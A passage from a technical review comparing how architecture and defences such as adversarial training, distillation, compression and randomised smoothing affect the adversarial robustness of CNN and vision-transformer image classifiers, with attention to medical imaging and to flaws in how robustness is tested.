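where d is the length of a patch vector, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. Suppose C · d · SNR² is 8. Without an attack, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. If τ is half of ‖μ‖, the exponent shrinks to a quarter of its size and the bound rises to e⁻², or about 14%.

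The middle case matters most for choosing a defence because a CNN cannot fail this way. Adversarial training with too large a budget could leave a transformer with attention that does nothing. But the proof assumes very wide layers, tiny initial weights, a small learning rate and an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation. Zhang, Ding and colleagues' experiments match the predicted pattern, on synthetic data with at most 22 training examples and on standard image datasets with added noise. Their advice to keep τ below ‖μ‖ / log d_h gives no usable number for a chest X-ray, because nobody knows ‖μ‖ and the theory doesn't specify the constants. They do not compare adversarial training with any other defence.

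### From interaction to prediction

There is reasonable evidence that a defence's effect depends on the architecture, but the best of it comes from studies of photographs. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is more convincing than any of the medical studies because it applied the same two defences to 40 backbones. The skin study would be strong medical evidence if a repeat with a stated budget and fresh attacks gave the same result.

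To predict the best defence from the architecture, researchers would have to test several defences on each of several architectures, with attacks designed for each pair, and then check the resulting rule on networks they had not used to form it. The skin study tested only one defence, which helped all three networks, so it cannot show which defence is best for any of them. SEViT, SEDA and dual batch normalisation were each tested on a single architecture. Mukta and colleagues give a guide that matches defences to types of network. For depthwise-separable CNNs, it recommends adversarial training, detection or a different network, but they tested neither adversarial training nor the finished detector.

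On average, TRADES suits convolutional and hybrid networks better than attention-based ones. This is the closest thing to a tested rule, but it can fail for a particular network. With DeiT-S, switching from classic adversarial training to TRADES lowered mean accuracy after ordinary pre-training but raised it after adversarial pre-training, so a developer could not have chosen the right loss from the architecture alone.

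## How much architecture, defence and their combination each contribute

The three views are that the architecture, the defence or the match between them accounts for most of the difference in robustness. When a study tests several architectures with and without a defence, two-way analysis of variance, a standard method, can divide the variation in its results into those three parts. The skin-disease and kidney-cancer studies published the figures needed for this but did not calculate the split, so the shares below are our own calculations from their results.

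### Splitting the skin-disease results

Let y_ij be the accuracy under attack of architecture i with defence j. The method writes each accuracy as a sum of four parts:

y_ij = m + A_i + D_j + I_ij

Here m is the mean of all the accuracies. A_i is the distance of architecture i's own mean from m, and D_j is the same for defence j. The interaction I_ij is whatever remains. If every I_ij were zero, the defence would add the same number of points to every network. With a architectures and b defences, the squared deviations add up exactly:

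Σ (y_ij − m)² = b Σ A_i² + a Σ D_j² + Σ I_ij²

Dividing each term on the right by the total on the left gives the shares for architecture, defence and interaction. These are the accuracies under PGD from *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, with their means:

| Network | No defence | Adversarial training | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 27.6% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
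| VGG16 | 54.4% | 82.6% | 68.5% |
| Mean | 50.7% | 84.7% | 67.7% |

The mean accuracies of the three architectures differ from the overall mean of 67.7% by −8.9, +8.1 and +0.8 points. The squares of these differences sum to 145.5, and doubling that for the two defence settings gives 290.9. The means for the two defence settings are 17.0 points below and above the overall mean. Summing the squares of these differences and tripling the result for the three architectures gives 1,740.8. The total sum of squares is 2,702.7, which leaves 671.0 for the interaction. Most of the interaction comes from ViT. Adding the average effects of ViT and of having no defence to the overall mean gives an expected accuracy of 67.7 − 8.9 − 17.0 = 41.8%, but the measured accuracy was 14.2 points lower.

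The defence therefore accounts for about 64% of the variation, the architecture for 11% and the interaction for 25%.

These shares depend heavily on which networks are included and how strongly each was attacked. The undefended ViT alone accounts for 59% of the total squared deviation. Leaving out ResNet-50 raises the defence share to 84% and lowers the interaction share to 12%. The two CNNs may also have faced a weaker attack than the ViT. If a direct attack had lowered all three undefended networks to 27.6%, the defence share would have been 99%.

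### The kidney slides give similar shares and the opposite pattern

With two architectures and two defence settings, the calculation only requires squaring three differences. At ε = 0.0015, the largest of the three low budgets that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used, ResNet's AUROC rose from 0.429 without a defence to 0.932 with adversarial training, and ViT's rose from 0.827 to 0.906.

- Architecture: the means are 0.6805 for ResNet and 0.8665 for ViT, a difference of 0.186.
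- Defence: the means are 0.628 without it and 0.919 with it, a difference of 0.291.
- Interaction: the defence added 0.503 to ResNet and 0.079 to ViT, and half the difference between these gains is 0.212.

The defence accounts for about 52% of the variation, its interaction with the architecture for 27% and the architecture for 21%, based on squares of 0.085, 0.045 and 0.035 respectively.

The two studies contradict each other, although their percentages look like a rough replication. On skin photographs, the undefended ViT was the weakest network and gained most from adversarial training, whereas on kidney slides it was much the stronger network and gained less. The percentages are calculated from squared effects, so opposite interactions can produce the same percentage, and a hospital could not use the percentages alone to decide which network to defend.

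The shares also change with the perturbation budget:

| Budget (ε) | Defence | Architecture | Interaction | Range of the four AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 17% | 2% | 82% | 0.919 to 0.951 |
| 0.00075 | 46% | 20% | 34% | 0.749 to 0.944 |
| 0.0015 | 52% | 21% | 27% | 0.429 to 0.932 |

At the smallest budget, the interaction between architecture and defence accounts for 82% of the variation in AUROC, but that variation is very small. Adversarial training raised ResNet's AUROC by 0.032 and lowered ViT's by 0.012, from 0.944 to 0.932. Over the five repeated runs, the standard deviations of those two ViT figures were 0.011 and 0.007, so the drop is about as large as the spread between runs.

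Both calculations use only one number for each combination of architecture and defence, so they cannot distinguish a true interaction from noise. Chance differences between training runs affect all three shares. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained each network five times, and their individual results would allow a proper test, but the split above uses only the averages. The spread can be small on standard photograph benchmarks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 42.97 ± 0.65% under AutoAttack for a small adversarially trained ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Medical test sets are often smaller, and the undefended ViT's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.032 at the largest attack budget on the kidney data.

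Including undefended networks also increases the share of variation attributed to defence. At 4/255 on ImageNet, undefended networks fall to 0%, so almost any defence that works will account for most of the variation. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to use a defence, but a developer who has already decided to use one needs to know how much architecture matters among defended networks. In the skin study, the three defended networks were within 8.4 points of one another, while the undefended ones were spread over 42.4 points.

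### Where VGG stands among convolutional networks

This breakdown treats each network separately, although the debate is usually about "CNNs" versus "transformers". That comparison is useful only if convolutional networks are similarly robust to one another. VGG is a good test of this because it has the simplest structure of the common convolutional networks.

An early comparison gave VGG a respectable place. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 undefended ImageNet networks, all convolutional, and measured the smallest change that produced a randomly chosen wrong class. VGG-16 had a clean accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 75.6% for a ResNet of 50 layers and 77.8% for one of 152. Yet VGG-16 lay on the frontier, meaning that no other network clearly beat it on both accuracy and robustness. For the networks on that frontier, Su and colleagues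 fitted the curve

L∞ distance = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate)

The curve predicts a distance of about 0.026 for VGG-16 and 0.018 for the 152-layer ResNet, so an attacker would need to change each pixel roughly 40% more to fool VGG-16.

Su and colleagues also found that robustness differed between families of networks but was similar within a family, whatever the depth. AlexNet, an even older and simpler design than VGG, was the hardest to fool, and a small MobileNet was among the easiest, so convolutional networks already varied widely in robustness in 2018. Su and colleagues read their curve as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, had concluded that better networks, including ResNets, were less vulnerable. In the 2021 comparison of ready-made networks, VGG-16 did slightly better than a ResNet-50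 variant at ε = 0.001, the same order that Su and colleagues found.

In a newer comparison by Zarras et al., VGG ranked near the top or near the bottom depending on the attack. They attacked VGG11, an 11-layer version, along with a fully connected network, MobileNetV2 and two small CNNs, the 1990s design LeNet and one they call Simple CNN. They used three datasets of small images and ran each attack five times, but tested no defences. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothes, VGG11 had a clean accuracy of 87%. Its accuracy fell to 74% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, still the highest of the five networks, but to 13% under PGD, compared with 57% for LeNet and 63% for the fully connected network.

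Zarras et al. credit VGG11's depth for its resistance to FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, but suggest that the same depth made it fragile under PGD. Since they use depth to account for opposite results, it does not explain much. The paper also acknowledges using the same attack settings for every network, without tuning. On handwritten digits, VGG11 kept 94% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it should have fooled the network nearly every time. It probably stopped too early. The rankings may therefore reflect how well each attack ran more than how robust the networks are.

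### Accuracy under attack and the drop in accuracy

Zarras et al. report the damage from each attack as a drop in accuracy. Subtracting the drop from the clean accuracy gives the accuracy that remained. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the networks very differently:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Drop under PGD | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 18% | 11 points | 7% |
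| Fully connected | 39% | 32 points | 7% |
| LeNet | 48% | 37 points | 11% |
| VGG11 | 50% | 38 points | 12% |
| Simple CNN | 61% | 43 points | 18% |

MobileNetV2's accuracy dropped the least, but it tied for the lowest accuracy under attack. Its accuracy had little room to fall, since random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Simple CNN kept the highest accuracy under attack despite the largest drop. Zarras et al. nevertheless attribute MobileNetV2's "strong resistance" to PGD to its skip connections and separable convolutions.

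The same problem affects VGG16 in the skin study. After adversarial training, its accuracy under attack was only 1.4 points below its original clean accuracy, compared with 4.4 points for ViT and 12.6 for ResNet-50. By that measure VGG16 was the most robust of the three. But ViT classified more of the attacked images correctly, 90.0% compared with 82.6% for VGG16, because its original clean accuracy was ten points higher.

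Some studies divide the accuracy under attack by the clean accuracy instead of subtracting one from the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) did this when comparing 326 ImageNet networks, to make the robustness score depend less on each network's clean accuracy. The ratio suits a study of what makes networks fragile, but it can overstate the benefit of a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as adversarial training did in that comparison, because a lower clean accuracy raises the ratio. For patients, it is more useful to report the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack side by side.

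### VGG-16 after adversarial training

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, provide some of the few recent results for a robustly trained VGG-16. They used CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and compared methods that enlarge the margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. The simpler method, from Elsayed and colleagues, estimates this distance as

R ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

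where z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_k is the logit of a wrong class and the gradients are taken with respect to the image. For a linear classifier this is exact. It is the calculation that gave 0.1/6 in the three-pixel example.

The more complex method, DyART, searches for the nearest boundary point with FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. It penalises small margins most and ignores images the network already misclassifies. It also calculates more accurately how changing the weights would move the boundary. Brooks and colleagues added some of DyART's features to the simpler method one at a time. The table shows the versions that did best against AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss, the first attack in AutoAttack.

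| Training of VGG-16 | Clean accuracy | AutoPGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin method | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Simple method with ordinary training first and a heavier penalty on small margins | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The third network would look like the best of the four if tested only with AutoPGD. Its accuracy fell from 49.26% to 0.13% under the full set of attacks, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. DyART's protection held up, but it reduced clean accuracy by 16 points. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART held up because it treats the weights more accurately.

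With the same network, dataset and budget, changing the training method raised VGG-16's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 33%. It is less clear whether 33% is poor for a CNN. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer ResNet, also on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 37.20% with MMA, a margin-based method, to 50.09% with AWP, which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. VGG-16's result is 4 points below the bottom of that range, a smaller gap than the 13 points between the best and worst training methods. Brooks and colleagues also left out two parts of the original DyART recipe, averaging the weights over training and adding 10 million synthetic images. A VGG-16 trained with every available improvement might match a small ResNet, but these results don't test that.

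### Changing only the first layers

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) shows how much robustness can vary within one architecture family after a small change to the stem, the part that first turns pixels into features. A standard ViT has a patch stem, which turns each 16×16 square of pixels into a vector in a single step. ConvNeXt, although convolutional, does the same with 4×4 squares. Singh and colleagues replaced these patch stems with convolutional stems, which shrink the image gradually through a short stack of overlapping filters. The new stem has four such layers in ViT and two in ConvNeXt-T, each followed by normalisation and GELU. The change added 0.7 million parameters to ViT-S's 22.1 million and almost none to ConvNeXt-T.

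They also included an isotropic ConvNeXt, which has the same overall layout as a ViT but uses depthwise convolutions where the ViT has self-attention. All the networks had adversarial training against L∞ attacks at 4/255. Singh and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on 5,000 images, both at that budget and with an L2 budget of 2, a kind of attack that the networks had not met in training. These are the results after 300 epochs:

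| Network | Stem | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S | Patch | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% |

With the patch stem, replacing self-attention with convolution in the same layout changed robust accuracy by 0.2 points under the L∞ attack, while the two convolutional networks with that stem differed by 4.4 points. Under the L2 attack, the new stem raised robust accuracy by 10 to 13 points in every network, and the three families differed by no more than 2 points when they had the same stem. Singh and colleagues say it is still unclear why the stem helps so much against unfamiliar attacks.

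Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were almost equal under L∞ attacks, but they differed widely under an L2 attack, which they had not been trained against. In Singh and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50's accuracy was 35.54% under the L∞ attack and 18.16% under the L2 attack, while DeiT-S's was 36.56% and 41.40%. Self-attention is unlikely to explain the L2 gap on its own, because a ConvNeXt-T, which has no self-attention, reached 45.32% under the L2 attack after another team had trained it against L∞ attacks.

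Singh and colleagues trained each of the six networks with four recipes, so the method from the start of this section also applies to their results. The first recipe started from random weights and used light augmentation. The second started from a network with ordinary training, the third added heavy augmentation, and the fourth extended training from 50 to 300 epochs. All 24 classifiers were adversarially trained, so the comparison has no undefended baseline to increase the share attributed to training. The share attributed to architecture can be divided further into family and stem.

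| Source of variation | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 76% | 29% |
| Family | 12% | 1% |
| Stem | 6% | 55% |
| Family and stem in combination | 2% | 2% |
| Training recipe and architecture in combination | 4% | 13% |

Results from the same 24 classifiers support the training view under one attack and the architectural view under the other. Under the latter attack, the architectural feature that matters is the stem, which can be changed within any of the three families. Whether a network is convolutional or a transformer explains little of the variation in robustness against L∞ attacks and almost none against L2 attacks.

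This split has the same weakness as the medical ones, because each combination appears only once. Most of training's share also comes from the weakest recipe, so a comparison that started from the second recipe would give training less weight. But the stem's effect under the L2 attack is hard to attribute to chance, because it appears in all three families and with every recipe, except for ConvNeXt-T after the second recipe, where both stems reach 42.4%.

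## Whether the tests used strong enough attacks

Every comparison so far depends on attacks finding the adversarial examples that exist. If an attack misses more of them on one network than on another, two equally robust networks can appear to differ. Suppose two networks each classify 100 images correctly, and for each network 80 of these images have an adversarial example within the budget. Both networks then have a true robust accuracy of 20%. If the attack finds 76 of the 80 on the first network and 48 on the second, the measured accuracies are 24% and 52%, and the 28-point gap comes entirely from the attack. A weak attack can create the same kind of gap between a network with a defence and the same network without it.

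Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested undefended networks in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, using a budget of 8/255 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Under FGSM, ResNet50 kept 92.9% accuracy and ViT-B/16 kept 83.1%. Under iFGSM, which takes ten smaller steps, ResNet50 kept 4.0% and ViT-B/16 kept 0.6%. With FGSM alone, both networks would have looked robust, and ResNet50 would have led by about ten points.

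### How defensive distillation hid its gradients

Defensive distillation shows how gradient masking can make a defence look strong. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* tested it on two nine-layer CNNs, one for MNIST handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. The attack made large changes to at most 112 input values and tried to get each of 100 images misclassified as each of the nine other classes. With distillation at a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

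The explanation offered was that a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability p is

∂p/∂x = (1/T) · p(1 − p) · ∂(z₁ − z₂)/∂x

where z₁ and z₂ are the logits. If the logits stay the same, a larger T gives a smaller gradient. The paper argued that the weights keep this low sensitivity when T returns to 1 for use. The measured gradients seemed to confirm it. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images after distillation, compared with 8 images before it.

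But training at T = 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1, logits this large make the gradient round to zero.

The three-pixel classifier from the first section shows why this gives no protection. Multiplying its score by 2,000 raises the abnormal image's score from 0.1 to 200. The probability of "normal" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged whatever the budget. But the score still changes sign at the same place, and a change of 0.0167 per pixel still reaches it, so the adversarial examples are as close as before.

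Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient direction by scaling the logits back down. Their modified version of the original attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded in 86% of attempts and needed to change 45 pixels, although they caution that they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

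In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner used three attacks of their own, one for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, and all three succeeded every time on both datasets. Distillation raised the average L2 change needed to reach a random target class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This made the networks somewhat harder to fool, but far less so than the fall in attack success from 95.89% to 0.45% had suggested. Carlini and Wagner also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST and found almost no correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example (−0.05). That distance should have grown with temperature if high temperatures were protective.

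Older attacks also failed for reasons other than vanishing gradients. One version of the original attack used the logits directly, so its gradients did not vanish. However, it treated all changes in the logits as equally important, even a rise from −100 to −90 that barely affects the output, and larger logits made this error worse. FGSM still failed after the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) had reported FGSM's failure as further evidence for the defence.

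In their 2025 survey, Chattopadhyay and colleagues still repeat the original claim that defensive distillation cut the attack success rate from 95% to under 0.5%, and their entry on it does not mention the later attacks.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Other defences failed in similar ways. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the attack limits set in the defences' own papers. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

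They describe three ways in which a defence can spoil gradients, and a remedy for each:

- A filter such as JPEG compression or rounding has no useful gradient, because its output moves in jumps. The attacker runs the real filter forwards but treats it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient.
- A defence with random steps gives a different gradient each time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
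- A defence that repeats an operation many times can make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker replaces the chain with a simpler function, or rewrites the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through it.

By 2020, researchers proposing a new defence nearly always tested it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and still circumvented all of them. The table gives some results from the two studies. The k-winners activation keeps only the largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero.

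| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, strongest version | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Coarse pixel coding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners activation | CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners activation with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

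The first row uses a small L2 budget, and the others use L∞ budgets of about 8/255. The last two rows are for ResNet-18, and the 32.8% is calculated only from images the network classified correctly before the attack.

Two of these defences made adversarial training less effective. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy without pixel coding and 30% with it. The attack used to train the network with pixel coding was too weak to find the remaining adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

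Detectors have the same problem. One of the thirteen defences flagged images whose logits reacted unusually to added noise, and its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of a clean image from another class. After they made the logits match under added noise as well, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the images. An attacker could try the same approach on SEViT's detector, which looks for disagreement between classifiers.

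Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. This limits what AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, can establish. It suits an ordinary trained network with useful gradients, but a system that includes a filter, a detector or a vote needs an attack on the whole system.

### Learned compression on ResNet50 and ViT

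The attacker's knowledge of a defence can also change which architecture seems to benefit from it. Räber and colleagues compressed images before passing them to ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. They compared JPEG with ELIC and HiFiC, which use neural networks to compress and rebuild the image. They hoped these two methods would keep what people notice and discard the perturbation.

Räber and colleagues ran each attack in two ways. In the first, the attacker used only the classifier's gradients and ignored the compression. They call this "black-box", although the attacker has the classifier's weights. In the second, the gradients also passed through the compression. The table shows accuracy on Imagenette under ten-step iFGSM at 8/255, where the undefended networks were 4% and 1% accurate.

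| Compression | ResNet50, compression ignored | ResNet50, gradients through compression | ViT, compression ignored | ViT, gradients through compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 98% | 21% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 98% | 28% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

When the attacker ignored the compression, how much the compression method mattered seemed to depend on the architecture. All three methods protected ResNet50 almost completely, but ViT's accuracy was about 40 points higher with learned compression than with JPEG. ELIC raised accuracy by 94 points for ResNet50 and 96 for ViT. When the attacker computed gradients through ELIC, these gains fell to 24 points for ResNet50 and 19 for ViT, so the CNN benefited more.

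The remaining protection also shrinks as the perturbation budget grows. When the attack's gradients passed through ELIC, ResNet50 kept 54% at 4/255, 28% at 8/255 and 18% at 12/255. These figures are upper bounds on robustness, since Räber and colleagues used no gradient-free attacks.

They also compressed images repeatedly, and present this as a much stronger defence. Five rounds of JPEG raised accuracy at 8/255 above 90%, although a single round had left 21% at best. Gradient masking is a more likely explanation for the gain, because a long chain of repeated operations can spoil gradients. A second round of JPEG at the same quality also changes a picture much less than the first, so further rounds should remove little more of the perturbation. A simple check would be to compute gradients as if the whole chain changed nothing, as Athalye and colleagues did for a single round of JPEG.

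### Diffusion purification on chest X-rays

Medical tests of diffusion purification have also assumed an attacker who ignores the defence. In *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers*, Imam, Huzaifa and Azz (2023) put a diffusion model in front of a ViT that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Their diffusion model blurs the image instead of adding random noise, then reconstructs a sharp one. They tested this defence with FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD at a single perturbation budget of 0.03, and report that it outperformed SEViT.

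The adversarial images were generated against the ViT alone, without taking the purifier into account. An attacker who knew about the purifier could make a stronger attack. In one version of the purifier, a single pass through a neural network reconstructs the image, so the attacker could compute gradients through the purifier and the ViT together. The tests therefore show that purification can remove perturbations that weren't designed to withstand it, which is a much weaker result than white-box robustness.

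PixelDefend, an older purifier, shows how large the difference can be. It uses another kind of image generator to move each picture towards a more probable one. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, but they had dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult and requiring too much computation. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by approximating the purifier's gradient, and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

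### Faults that inflate robustness

Attacks with too few steps and no random restarts can miss adversarial examples. The k-winners activation was tested with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. If one start has a 70% chance of finding an adversarial example and the starts are independent, five starts have a 99.8% chance. The benefit is smaller in practice because starts are rarely independent, but a single start is still a poor test.

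The skin-disease study doesn't state its attack budget, so its results can't be compared with those of other studies. Results at a single budget can also mislead, because they don't show whether a defence prevents attacks or only forces them to make a slightly larger change. Plotting accuracy against budget shows which. On the kidney slides, for example, ViT had a large lead at a budget of 0.0015 but none at 0.1.

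A gap of two or three points in accuracy from a single run is weak evidence of a real difference. With 500 test images and an accuracy of 85%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Variation between training runs and between random starts of the attack adds to this uncertainty.

Reusing old adversarial images after retraining can overstate a defence more than any of these. The three-pixel classifier shows how. FGSM at ε = 0.05 fooled it by changing the abnormal image (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) to (0.55, 0.45, 0.45). Suppose retraining changes the score from 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.4 to

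s = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ − 2.7

The original image now scores 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.5 − 2.7 = 0.2. The old adversarial image scores 1.10 + 1.35 + 0.45 − 2.7, which is also 0.2, so the old attack has no effect. But the new gradient points in another direction, so a fresh FGSM attack lowers all three pixels. This gives (0.55, 0.35, 0.45), which scores −0.1 and gets the wrong label.

The same error can affect a whole test set. Suppose an attack fools the original network on 70 of 100 images. The retrained network classifies 65 of those 70 adversarial images correctly, along with the other 30, so its accuracy on the old images is 95%. If a new attack fools the retrained network on 50 images, its robust accuracy is at most 50%, and the measured gain from the defence is 20 points instead of 65.

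### Checks that expose a weak test

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for lack of useful gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- The attack does not reach 100% success when there is no limit on the change.
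- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

The check with a very large budget is easy to run. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give that grey image only one label, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero for a network that uses more than one label. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had failed this check in its own paper, where attacks on MNIST at 0.5 did not bring accuracy to zero.

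The FGSM results from Räber and colleagues fail the last check. ResNet50's accuracy rose from 92.3% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 93.7% at 12/255, even though the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and argue that the five signs do not cover every case of spoiled gradients. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might miss some cases.

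They also recommend combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. If two attacks each leave 40 of 100 images correctly classified, a table that lists the attacks separately would show 40% for each. But if only 15 images are classified correctly under both attacks, robust accuracy is at most 15%.

### What a certificate adds

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Without relying on an attack, randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee that none exists within a certified L2 radius, so a weak attack cannot explain a difference between two certified results. Unequal denoisers may explain part of ViT-S/16's certified lead in the comparison by Shao and colleagues.

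The radius is small, and computing it takes a long time. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the lower estimate p in the radius formula is only 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. The table uses this best case with noise of σ = 0.25. The third column converts the radius to an equal change in every value of a 224×224 colour image. The times in the last column assume 5 milliseconds per copy, roughly what Räber and colleagues measured for ResNet50 on one graphics card.

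| Noisy copies | Largest certified L2 radius | Equal change per value | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.0010 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.0016 | 5 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.0021 | 50 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | About 8 minutes |

Using a thousand times as many noisy copies makes the radius only 2.5 times as large. Processing the copies in batches would save time but would not enlarge the radius. Covering an L∞ budget of 4/255 this way would require a radius of 6.1. Even if 100,000 copies all received the same label, that radius would require noise with σ = 1.6 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which would make any X-ray unreadable.

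A certificate also covers only a specified set of changes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed against certified defences. If a certificate is valid, such an attack can succeed only with a change larger than the certified radius, which a person may still not notice. For example, a small shift in brightness across a whole scan has a large L2 size because it alters every pixel.

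## Whether findings on photographs hold for medical images

The best-controlled comparisons of networks and defences used ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Medical images differ from those photographs in ways that could change the results. The datasets are often small, the views are standardised, the important detail may be a fine texture, and there may be only two classes. Many scans are greyscale, and some slides are too large for a network to process whole. Most medical classifiers also start from ImageNet weights. Finlayson and Kohane (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that medicine may be uniquely susceptible to attack, partly for technical reasons.

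Even if medical classifiers are more fragile than photograph classifiers, the ranking of architectures could stay the same, because every network might lose a similar amount of accuracy. There is much better evidence on fragility than on rankings.

### How much easier medical images are to attack

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for three two-class tasks. It had to find diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. These are its accuracies under white-box attacks at a perturbation budget of 1/255:

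| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than photographs, but their comparison mixes two kinds of attack. They say photographs often need a budget above 8/255, a figure taken from another paper's targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong class. Their own attacks could produce any wrong class, which is easier.

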